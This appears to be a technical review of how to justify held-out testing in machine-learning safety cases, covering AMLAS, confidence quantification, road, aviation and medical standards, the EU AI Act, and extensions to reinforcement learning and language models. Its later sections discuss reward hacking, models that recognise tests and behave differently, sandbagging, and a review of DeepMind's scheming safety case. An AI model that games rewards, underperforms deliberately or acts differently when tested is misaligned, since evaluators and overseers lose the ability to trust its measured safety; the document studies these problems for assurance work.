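> The internal test results indicate that the YOLOv5s detector (threshold 0.448) with its autoencoder filter (limit 0.004, active from 10 metres) satisfies performance requirements 1, 2 and 5 for two simulated adults in full view. They also indicate that it satisfies requirement 4, if the team ran no more than two candidates on these data. They do not show that ghost braking is rare, or that the model works for people who are partly hidden or who look different from these two adults. Whether requirement 6 is met depends on the system tests.

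The condition on requirement 4 comes from combining two rows of the table. The bound of 0.84% is based on three failures in about 920 cases, counted pessimistically. A Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates raises it to about 1.3%, above the limit of 1%, but raises the bound for missed pedestrians only to 1.9%, far below 7%. The missing count of test runs therefore matters for requirement 4 but hardly at all for the requirement on missed pedestrians, a difference that would not have been clear from a general remark about possible selection bias.

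With these exceptions, J4.1 no longer supports G4.2 as AMLAS words it, because that claim covers all the safety requirements, including the one about every situation in the operational design domain. The team has to narrow G4.2 or remove the exceptions. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues give four ways of dealing with an assurance deficit, and for the occluded pedestrians they might look like this:

- Change the design, for example by fitting a camera with a wider view.
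- Change the operation, by restricting SMIRK to roads with clear verges.
- Change the argument, by adding independent evidence that the car still stops in time when it detects these people late.
- Gather more evidence, with test scenarios in which the car moves and the pedestrian stays at the edge of the picture.

The doubt about other appearances turned out to matter most, since the filter later rejected many images of the construction worker. A team that had written "other clothes" in the last column would have known what to examine first in the verification results.

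Some doubts remain until the system is in use. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends claim points to these doubts with operational claim points, which connect arguments about operation to the design-time argument. In a real car, one could connect the doubt about clothing to a running count of how often the filter overrules the detector.

### How much is enough?

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues accept that engineers could keep collecting evidence for ever. They would match the effort spent on a deficit to its risk, which depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much that would damage the main argument. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly allow lower thresholds for evidence and rigour where a failure would do less harm, as aviation and car standards do with their graded levels, but they require sound logic at every level. For J4.1, this means that all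 six claims should appear even for a low-risk model. The team can vary the confidence level, the number of slices, how independent the label checkers are, and whether a sentence or a full argument supports each claim. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Assurance 2.0 leaves the thresholds to practitioners, so the team has to choose and defend its own.

Redundancy elsewhere in the system can also reduce the burden on the ML component. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues note that components without machine learning may provide a backup, and that the safety requirements allocated to the ML component should reflect this. The team should therefore take credit for redundancy when setting the requirement. If they have already raised the permitted miss rate from 0.5% to 2% because of a second sensor, they can't also cite that sensor in J4.1 as a reason to accept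 a small test set.

Later verification is a better reason for modest internal testing, because a bad model that passes the internal test still has to pass an independent one. But a failed verification uses up its data. Suppose half of a team's candidates are bad, a larger internal test would cut the chance of passing a bad one from 20% to 5%, and new verification data cost €200,000. The larger test then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.15 × €200,000 = €15,000 per candidate. If it costs €30,000, it isn't worth doing for that saving alone.

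Deferring a doubt to verification assumes that verification would catch the problem. All of SMIRK's data sets share the same walking paths, so a weakness connected with those paths would go undetected in both tests. J4.1 should defer a doubt to verification only if somebody has checked that the verification data can settle it.

### Putting a number on confidence in the argument

The 95% in a confidence bound accounts only for chance in the test results. It is not the team's confidence in its argument, which also depends on the criteria, the data and the log. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the argument, usually by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining these into a number for the top claim.

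A team's overall confidence in a justification depends heavily on how it combines its confidence in the individual claims. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of the six claims in J4.1. If all six must be true and are independent, overall confidence is 0.95⁶, or 74%. If the doubts may be related, the safe method is to add all six, at 5% each, which leaves 70% confidence. Averaging gives 95%. If confidence in one claim then falls to 10%, say because the developers turn out to have trained on some of the test images, the average is still 81%, but the product falls to 8%.

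Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They rebuilt the proposers' own examples where they could, changed the inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. In one technique, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When they lowered confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. If a technique averages confidence across claims, the result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

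More generally, Graydon and Holloway objected that most proposers offered only a single worked example with a plausible result as evidence. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such numbers to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also warned that the appearance of rigour could lead decision-makers to trust nonsense.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should first deal with the defeaters and check the logic, then calculate confidence only for arguments that survive. An argument with a hazard list that almost certainly has gaps would never reach the calculation. They have also stopped using multiplication as the general rule for combining confidence in smaller claims, and instead choose a formula based on how those claims relate to the larger one. They think that splitting one claim into ten is contrived, because ten small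 test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than the whole.

This answers the extreme cases, since nobody would calculate anything from a claim with a confidence of 0.01%. It helps less with claims of intermediate confidence, because somebody still has to decide whether a claim with 75% confidence counts as true, and the final number is sensitive to that decision. The reply also relies on reasoning and does not include the trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves report that few participants in surveys and interviews showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

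Burton and Herd take a position between the two. They object that an overall score needs reliable inputs, but the inputs are uncertain and partly subjective, and they conclude that a safety case for machine learning needs both qualitative arguments and quantitative evidence. They borrow a scale for the severity of uncertainty that runs from certainty through "mild", where there is enough information for a precise judgement, and "severe", where a judgement can only be partial, to ignorance. Applied to J4.1, the scale suggests giving numbers for the statistical claim, because they come from counting, and reasons for how well the data represent the road, because a figure such as 80% would only be an opinion.

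Rough numbers can still help a team decide what to do next. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple formula,

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂,

where *P* is the confidence in the argument, *R*₁ the risk if it is right and *R*₂ the risk if it is wrong. Say a team is 95% confident in a miss rate of 0.5%, but fears a rate of 10% if one of its claims is false. The expected rate is 0.475% + 0.5% = 0.975%. More than half comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the detector from 0.5% to 0.4% would help less than halving the doubt about the test data. That conclusion would survive fairly large errors in the invented figures.

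### Does a safety case encourage people to see what they hope to see?

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In the official Nimrod Review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the work became a paperwork exercise. According to Graydon and Holloway, Britain had introduced safety cases partly to avoid such thoughtless compliance, after an official committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged it.

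Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a general form of this objection in 2011. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. Confirmation bias may be why SMIRK's developers called the poor result for occluded pedestrians expected, though nobody can tell from a document.

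Defenders of safety cases mostly accept these criticisms but disagree about how to address them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, criticises current practice for confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact, and paperwork exercises. He expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools, and wants developers to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 make this search part of the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes doing so with counterclaims and with full counter-cases for the claim that the system lacks the property in question.

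Neither remedy works if the developers write all the defeaters themselves, since they can choose ones they know how to answer. It is better for someone outside the team to write the defeaters for each of the six claims before seeing the answers. It also helps to decide the limits and critical slices before the test.

There is little evidence on how well reviewers find flaws in safety arguments. William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments in 2006 and found enough faulty reasoning to sort it into types, but this shows only that flaws exist. The experiments, surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby mention mostly explore users' opinions about assessing such arguments.

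A team can at least measure how well its own reviews find flaws. It can plant a few errors in a draft of J4.1, such as a limit of 3% where the requirement has 1%, and count how many the reviewers report. It can also ask two reviewers to work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the two work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two safety engineers may overlook the same statistical mistake, which would make the estimate too low, so one reviewer should come from machine learning.

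## What do standards and regulators ask of held-out testing?

Developers often have to defend their sufficiency justification to a regulator, or to an assessor who applies a standard that their company follows. The documents used in these assessments differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is a law. Guidance from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes what an applicant should submit, but the applicant may propose an alternative. The standards for road vehicles are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Under any of these documents, developers generally have to work out a model's numerical limits themselves. The documents also differ on whether developers must set those limits before testing, keep the test data independent, state their statistical confidence and write a safety case.

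### Road vehicles

A carmaker that uses machine learning in an emergency brake has to deal with two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a programming error or a broken chip, and requires a safety case. ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the name "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. For example, SMIRK's filter was running as programmed when it rejected the construction worker.

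Under ISO 21448, engineers set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they will tolerate, and derive validation targets from it. If they accept at most one case of ghost braking per million kilometres and want 95% confidence, their target is about three million kilometres without one. The limit is therefore set before the test, but the team chooses the confidence level. These targets concern the vehicle's behaviour, and the standard covers machine learning in an annex, so it offers little help with a set of held-out images.

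ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) fills much of this gap. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later convert into one or withdraw. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. According to its introduction, it has few detailed requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. It concentrates instead on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument.

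Engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 choose metrics and thresholds while they derive the safety requirements, well before they test the model. When they specify the data, they have to consider whether the data sets are independent, among other properties. The standard covers numerical targets and qualitative arguments together, and engineers set the confidence level for each project. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, so a limit on how often the model may miss occluded pedestrians would still have to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle.

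An annex in the August 2024 draft contains an example argument for supervised learning, with assurance claim points on an assumption, a strategy and a piece of evidence. The claim point on evidence does the same job as the AMLAS claim point on the link between claim G4.2 and the internal test results. ISO labels the annex as informative, so companies don't have to follow it and could use the AMLAS pattern instead.

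UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, not driver-assistance systems like SMIRK. It requires a safety case and lists the topics that the case must address, including the data for training and testing ML components. An assessor checks whether the developers have dealt with each topic convincingly. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a model and no general confidence level, so two companies could set very different limits and both conform.

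### Aviation

Aviation engineers give each item of software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For ordinary software at the higher levels, they measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Regulators therefore have to rely more on the data and on how the model performs on new inputs.

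The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. They contain numbered objectives for what EASA calls learning assurance, and several bear directly on held-out testing:

- Applicants define suitable performance metrics and check the model against them on independent data sets that reflect operating conditions.
- They provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data it learned from (objective LM-04).
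- They document every conversion between the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft, and show that it has not made the model worse. If they later change the hardware or software platform, they have to work out which objectives to reassess.

A generalisation bound can come from theory, but the result is usually worthless for a large network. If training could produce |*H*| different models and *n* independent examples are available, a standard bound on the gap between training error and true error, with 95% confidence, is

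√((ln |*H*| + ln 20) ÷ 2*n*).

A network with seven million 32-bit parameters has 2^224,000,000 possible settings. With 100,000 training examples, the formula gives a gap of at most 28, or 2,800 percentage points, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. For one model that the developers fixed before the test, |*H*| is 1, and 3,000 independent test images give a bound of 2.2 percentage points. Held-out data are therefore the practical way to obtain a useful bound, and EASA expects applicants to verify their predicted bound on the test data set. Even 2.2 points is too loose for a limit such as 0.1%, for which the exact binomial calculation works much better.

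EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find usable methods for these objectives. In its slides for EASA, the project team reported a notable lack of tools for checking whether data are complete and representative. An applicant may therefore have to invent part of the method.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in items at assurance levels A or B. That exclusion makes statistical sense, since no realistic test could show that catastrophic failures are as rare as regulators expect.

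The concept papers are not regulations. EASA applies them to individual projects through special conditions, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority has drawn on the first paper for a similar document, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. The binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024, a proposal for detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the November proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second rule proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

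EASA asks applicants to show that they have met the objectives and to link their evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. It does not ask for an AMLAS-style safety case. The overview also includes a rule that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A team that used a model to label test images and had people check only a sample would therefore probably have to qualify the labelling tool.

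The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers each application individually. A company proposes how it will show that its system is safe, and it and the FAA record the agreed method in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an application from Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. Collins's neural network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company submitted the network's operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

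Held-out testing is easy here because the older algorithm should be able to supply the correct answer for as many test inputs as the engineers want. A pedestrian detector has no such reference, so although the agreement with Collins shows that the FAA can accept a neural network, it gives little indication of how many test cases the agency would want for a camera system.

The US and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, meant to provide a common development process for ML in aircraft and ground systems. Such a standard helps with certification only when regulators accept it as a means of compliance. EASA's 2026 overview refers authorities to the concept paper and the November proposal but does not mention the joint standard.

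### Medical devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers submit a test protocol with acceptance criteria and a statistical analysis plan, and report the results with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example because they come from different hospitals. These recommendations aren't binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores them. The FDA avoids the usual ML term "validation data" for tuning data because, in device regulation, validation has the legal meaning of confirming that a device meets the requirements of its intended use.

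The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. One principle is that training and test sets must be independent, and developers must consider patients, data acquisition methods and hospitals as possible sources of dependence. Another calls for statistically sound test plans. The principles are only a few pages long and set no confidence level or minimum number of cases.

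Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, on patients from ten primary-care clinics. They set the endpoints in advance, at a sensitivity (recall) of 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) of 82.5%. They reported a sensitivity of 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. This exceeded the endpoint, but it doesn't show with 95% confidence that the program's true sensitivity is above 85%. The FDA authorised the device in 2018.

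The FDA does not generally require a safety case for AI software. Manufacturers document how they identified and controlled risks, and the FDA has recommended full safety assurance cases only for a few products, notably infusion pumps. In England, by contrast, the clinical safety standard for health software, DCB0129, requires manufacturers to produce a clinical safety case report.

### The EU AI Act

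The AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses limits most directly. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They can test at any time during development, but must test before the system goes on the market. Article 3 defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before release. Article 10 requires the data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

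The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", and the wording of Article 9 allows two readings. With a limit of 7%, a detector that misses 5 of 100 pedestrians passes if the threshold applies to the observed miss rate, but fails if the provider must show that the true miss rate is at most 7%.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, argues for the stricter approach. It names three necessary elements: a precise definition of the distribution of cases in the application, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and statistically valid tests on independent random samples. Under this approach, keeping a convenient collection of images out of training would not be enough to justify using it as test data. The provider would still need extra tests for rare conditions such as heavy rain.

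Providers have to record the test procedures, metrics and characteristics of the test data in the technical documentation, along with dated and signed test reports. They don't have to write a safety case, so a provider could file every required document without explaining why the test results are sufficient.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission reported that consultations had revealed problems that could keep the rules from applying on time. EU lawmakers have since postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

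Article 9 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU institutions must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for these sectors. EASA's November 2025 proposal, for example, responds to the section of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 10. An emergency brake like SMIRK would come under vehicle law, so its developers would have to meet requirements like Article 9's only once lawmakers added them to that law.

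### Where people use AMLAS

Companies choose whether to follow AMLAS, and its influence on regulation is indirect. Paterson and colleagues, who include several of its creators, report that it has been used in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. They also name three pieces of guidance that it has supported: a guide to assuring AI from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, supplementary guidance from the English National Health Service, and ISO/PAS 8800.

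The healthcare projects had particular trouble with the early stages. For the program that recommends sepsis treatment, clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. A prostate cancer diagnosis project found a new hazard after deployment. The system could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark only part of the cancer on the map it showed to the doctor. Such a case would have passed a test that scored only the classification. The team had to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

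In aerospace, engineers applied the whole method to a system that raises wildfire alerts and built the argument around missed fires and false alarms. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with standards for the whole system, such as ISO 21448 for cars, because a component can meet its own requirements while the system around it is unsafe. They do not settle how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. Regulators mostly leave both questions to developers, so a team that follows AMLAS and its sector's rules still has to answer them itself.

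### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in October 2026 | Limits set before testing? | Independent test data? | Statistical confidence stated? | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | Yes, for the vehicle function | Little on ML data | Team chooses | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Yes, with the safety requirements | Yes | Left to the project | Yes |
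| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 | Developer justifies them | Developer justifies the data | Left to the safety case | Yes |
| EASA | Guidance in use, rules proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a generalisation bound | No, a list of objectives |
| FAA | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | No |
| FDA | Draft guidance of 2025 | Yes | Yes, preferably from other sites | Yes, as confidence intervals | Only for a few products |
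| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No, technical documentation |

The regimes agree most on setting limits in advance and least on what "independent" means. Most apply the word to the data, meaning that the model must not have learned from the test cases or closely related ones. AMLAS also calls for independent people to handle the verification data. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, so the developers themselves may carry out the "independent evaluation".

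The Act's definitions affect how a team should label its data sets. Its "validation data" include data for evaluating a trained model and tuning the learning process. Internal test data come close to that description when developers use them to compare candidates and decide whether to retrain a model. The AMLAS verification data fit the Act's definition of testing data much better, and also fit what the FDA means by independent test data. A team that offered its internal results as the final test would have to show that nobody had used them to choose or revise the model.

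The regimes also differ on whether developers must write an argument to accompany their evidence. With the FDA or under the AI Act, a manufacturer submits documents, and the reviewer must judge whether they make a sufficient case. Under ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, developers must make that case themselves. A written argument exposes weak reasoning earlier, but it also lets developers try to persuade the reviewer, which risks confirmation bias.

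Standards and regulators also differ on how far the rest of the system can reduce the demands on a model. The AMLAS guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, allows a looser requirement on the model when the system has a backup component. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in assurance level merely because the ML component is part of a larger system. A second sensor might still justify a higher permitted miss rate for an aircraft's detector, but the developers would have to test that detector with the full rigour of its assigned level.

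## Does the argument carry over to reinforcement learning and language models?

The argument pattern assumes a model that learns from labelled examples and then stays the same in use. Paterson and colleagues describe the main focus of AMLAS as offline supervised learning, and add in a footnote that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than generative AI. Reinforcement learning and large language models therefore fall outside its main scope. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards for its actions, so there are no labelled answers to hold back for testing. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text and can respond to almost any request.

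### Testing a model that acts

A model that steers a vehicle affects what it senses next, whereas a detector's output doesn't change the camera image it is given. Two steering models that start in the same place soon face different situations, so no fixed set of inputs can test both. Imrie and colleagues' adaptation, AMLAS-RL, therefore replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

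Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The model receives 48 readings from range sensors and sets the speed of each wheel. The internal test plan has 1,000 trials with the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle in random positions. A trial ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy. In the safety case, context C4.3 would have to identify the simulator, the rule for placing objects, the conditions that end a trial and the number of trials, because changing any of these changes the test.

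A plan has some advantages over a fixed test set. Each trial is naturally an independent case, unlike SMIRK's successive images, and the team can generate new trials for every candidate, which avoids most of the bias from reusing test data. But training and testing use the same simulator, so neither would reveal a flaw in it. Imrie and colleagues assume for their example that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and plan to continue with a physical robot.

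Because the model has complete control of the vehicle, the vehicle's safety requirements are also the model's. The table gives the results. To produce the last column, the verification team used 5,000 more trials to estimate how the vehicle moves between simplified states, then calculated the outcomes with model-checking software.

| Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
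|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | Average 15.94 | Average 15.51 | Average 23.48 | Average 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues took the internal results as an indication that the vehicle met its requirements. But when the verification team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it failed to meet the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans.

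The paper gives no confidence intervals, and they would have changed the verdict on the first requirement. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower bound is 57.6%, so the test doesn't show that the vehicle succeeds at least 60% of the time. Showing that would have taken 626 successes. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 41,000 trials for an even chance of showing that it is above 60%. That many trials would be impractical on a real road but may be feasible in a simulator.

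The failure near the obstacle may also be due to chance, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or lower in about a quarter of such tests. The observed collision rate there, 7.6%, is within the limit, but its upper bound of about 11% is not.

The second requirement has a different problem. It limits each mission to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the test checks only the average. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 timesteps there and the rest spent 49, the average would be 16, yet a quarter of missions would break the limit. The real times in unsafe zones probably vary a lot, since successful missions lasted 89 timesteps on average, while the 32% or so that ran out of energy lasted 250. A collision also ends the trial, so crashing early can lower the average. The criterion should be the share of missions that exceed the limit.

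Two errors in the paper would matter in a real safety case. A collision rate of 7.56% can't come from 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions. The model-checking formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions.

Developers also have to keep the reward separate from the acceptance criteria. The vehicle gains reward for approaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Training therefore penalizes 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone as much as one collision, a trade-off that is not in the safety requirements. A model can also earn a high reward in an undesirable way, which is called reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might endanger its cargo. They therefore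 want the development log to include the reward function, and the verification team to measure safety directly.

### Where the argument weakens for language models

Developers discover much of what a language model can do after training it, and its behaviour depends on the instructions, documents and tools it receives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a safety case for such a system can't rely only on a specification fixed at design time. The requirements are also harder to define. Whether an image contains a pedestrian is usually clear, but a requirement to avoid dangerous medical advice needs a definition of "dangerous", and two doctors may disagree about the same answer.

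Where no correct answer exists, a team can claim that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues, an Australian research team, reviewed 112 studies and found that such claims often did not define the limits or how safe the comparison system was. Their own case study describes a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% with two people and 2.8% with one person and the model.

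Lee and colleagues set the acceptable difference at 5%, but they give the measured difference as −0.2 percentage points in one place and 2.8% in another. If the limit applies to the difference, a model with an inconsistency of 8% would pass as "no worse" than people with 3%. If it applies to the model's own figure, the comparison with people doesn't affect the result. A person and a model can also agree because they make the same mistake.

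Engineers also cannot list everything that people will ask a chatbot, whereas they can list the roads and weather for a car. The team can narrow the claim, for example to a system that handles only text from internal sources and serves only authorised employees, and then define slices and estimate how often each occurs. The internal test results don't cover any other purpose that users later find for the system.

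Public test questions may have been in the training data, and a team that builds on somebody else's model usually can't check, as with an inherited detector. It can write new questions and compare the model's results on the two sets. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe answers to 3 of 300 published questions and 15 of 300 new ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such comparisons. The new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet images probably were, but the team should use the worse result until it knows whether they are.

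Somebody, or another model, also has to grade the answers, and grading mistakes distort the measured rate as wrong labels do. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of questions, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. It flags 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of all answers. The team can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate),

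which gives (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 1%. The correction is fragile when harm is rare. If the grader's real false alarm rate were 2.5%, the same formula would give 1.6%. The team therefore needs people to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, and has to include the uncertainty about the grader in its bound.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A pedestrian detector can also do better in tests than on the road, but only because the images differ. Suppose a language model gives unsafe answers to 5% of ordinary requests but to none that look like tests, and 60% of the team's questions look like tests. The team would measure a rate of 2%, and more questions of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. It helps to make the questions resemble real requests and to compare the results with records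 from actual use.

Finally, the model may change after testing. If a team uses a model through a provider's service, the provider can update it, and the team can't detect the change by hashing the model file because it doesn't have the file. The next best check is to rerun a fixed set of questions regularly and compare failure rates rather than individual answers, which may differ from run to run even when the model is unchanged.

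### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim that its developers didn't intend. In one branch, the company argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, to cause severe harm. In the other, the company argues from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need.

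Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests. But they found that DeepMind described its evaluations in detail without linking them to specific safety requirements or confidence targets, so a traceability table would have no chain from the results back to a hazard. DeepMind set thresholds but called them "somewhat arbitrary", and DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm.

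The number of tests also overstated the evidence. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests. If the model had failed every test, and the tests were a random sample of relevant situations, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations it could handle would be 63% with three tests, compared with 24% with eleven. They consider only two of the stealth tests to be meaningful support for the claim. They conclude that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

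A broken camera setting or a confusing image usually makes a pedestrian detector look worse, so the team investigates. But when the aim is to show that a model can't do something, a faulty test makes it look safer, and so does sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind offered no proof that sandbagging hadn't occurred. Proof is probably too much to ask, but a team can try different instructions and tools, or reward the model for success, and report whether the results improve.

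Some of the criticisms are weaker than others. The reviewers argue that harm doesn't require great stealth, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold in their own definition of severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, which makes them weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers also applied Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create, and some of their findings concern departures from its preferred form of argument.

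DeepMind itself had listed many of the doubts, including sandbagging and noisy comparisons with people. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the document had supported a decision to release the model or was exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft, but their paper includes no reply.

### Which other evidence could help?

Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests. Lee and colleagues distinguish seven types of evidence and suggest what to check in each type except mechanistic evidence. The last column of the table shows what each type could add to an internal test.

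| Evidence | What to check | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical: tests and user studies | Representative data, repeatable procedure, coverage | The failure counts |
| Comparative: benchmarks against people or other systems | Fair comparison, same scope, statistical significance | A limit where no correct answer exists |
| Model-based: calculations of risk | Open assumptions, fit with data, sensitivity | The link from a failure rate to harm |
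| Expert-derived: structured judgement | Range of expertise, open reasoning, stated uncertainty | Grading rules and critical slices |
| Formal verification: mathematical proof | Sound proofs, match with the real system | Firm limits on what the model can access |
| Operational: records from use | Recent, authentic, linked to a version | A check on whether test results hold in use |
| Mechanistic: study of the model's internal workings | No specific check given | Signs of an ability that the tests didn't reveal |

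Of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, about 40 explicitly use empirical evidence, while only six use mechanistic evidence, the type that could help most with sandbagging. Formal verification is easier to apply to the ordinary software around a language model than to the model itself. For example, a proof that the system has no network connection holds however the model behaves in tests, as long as the installed software matches the proof.

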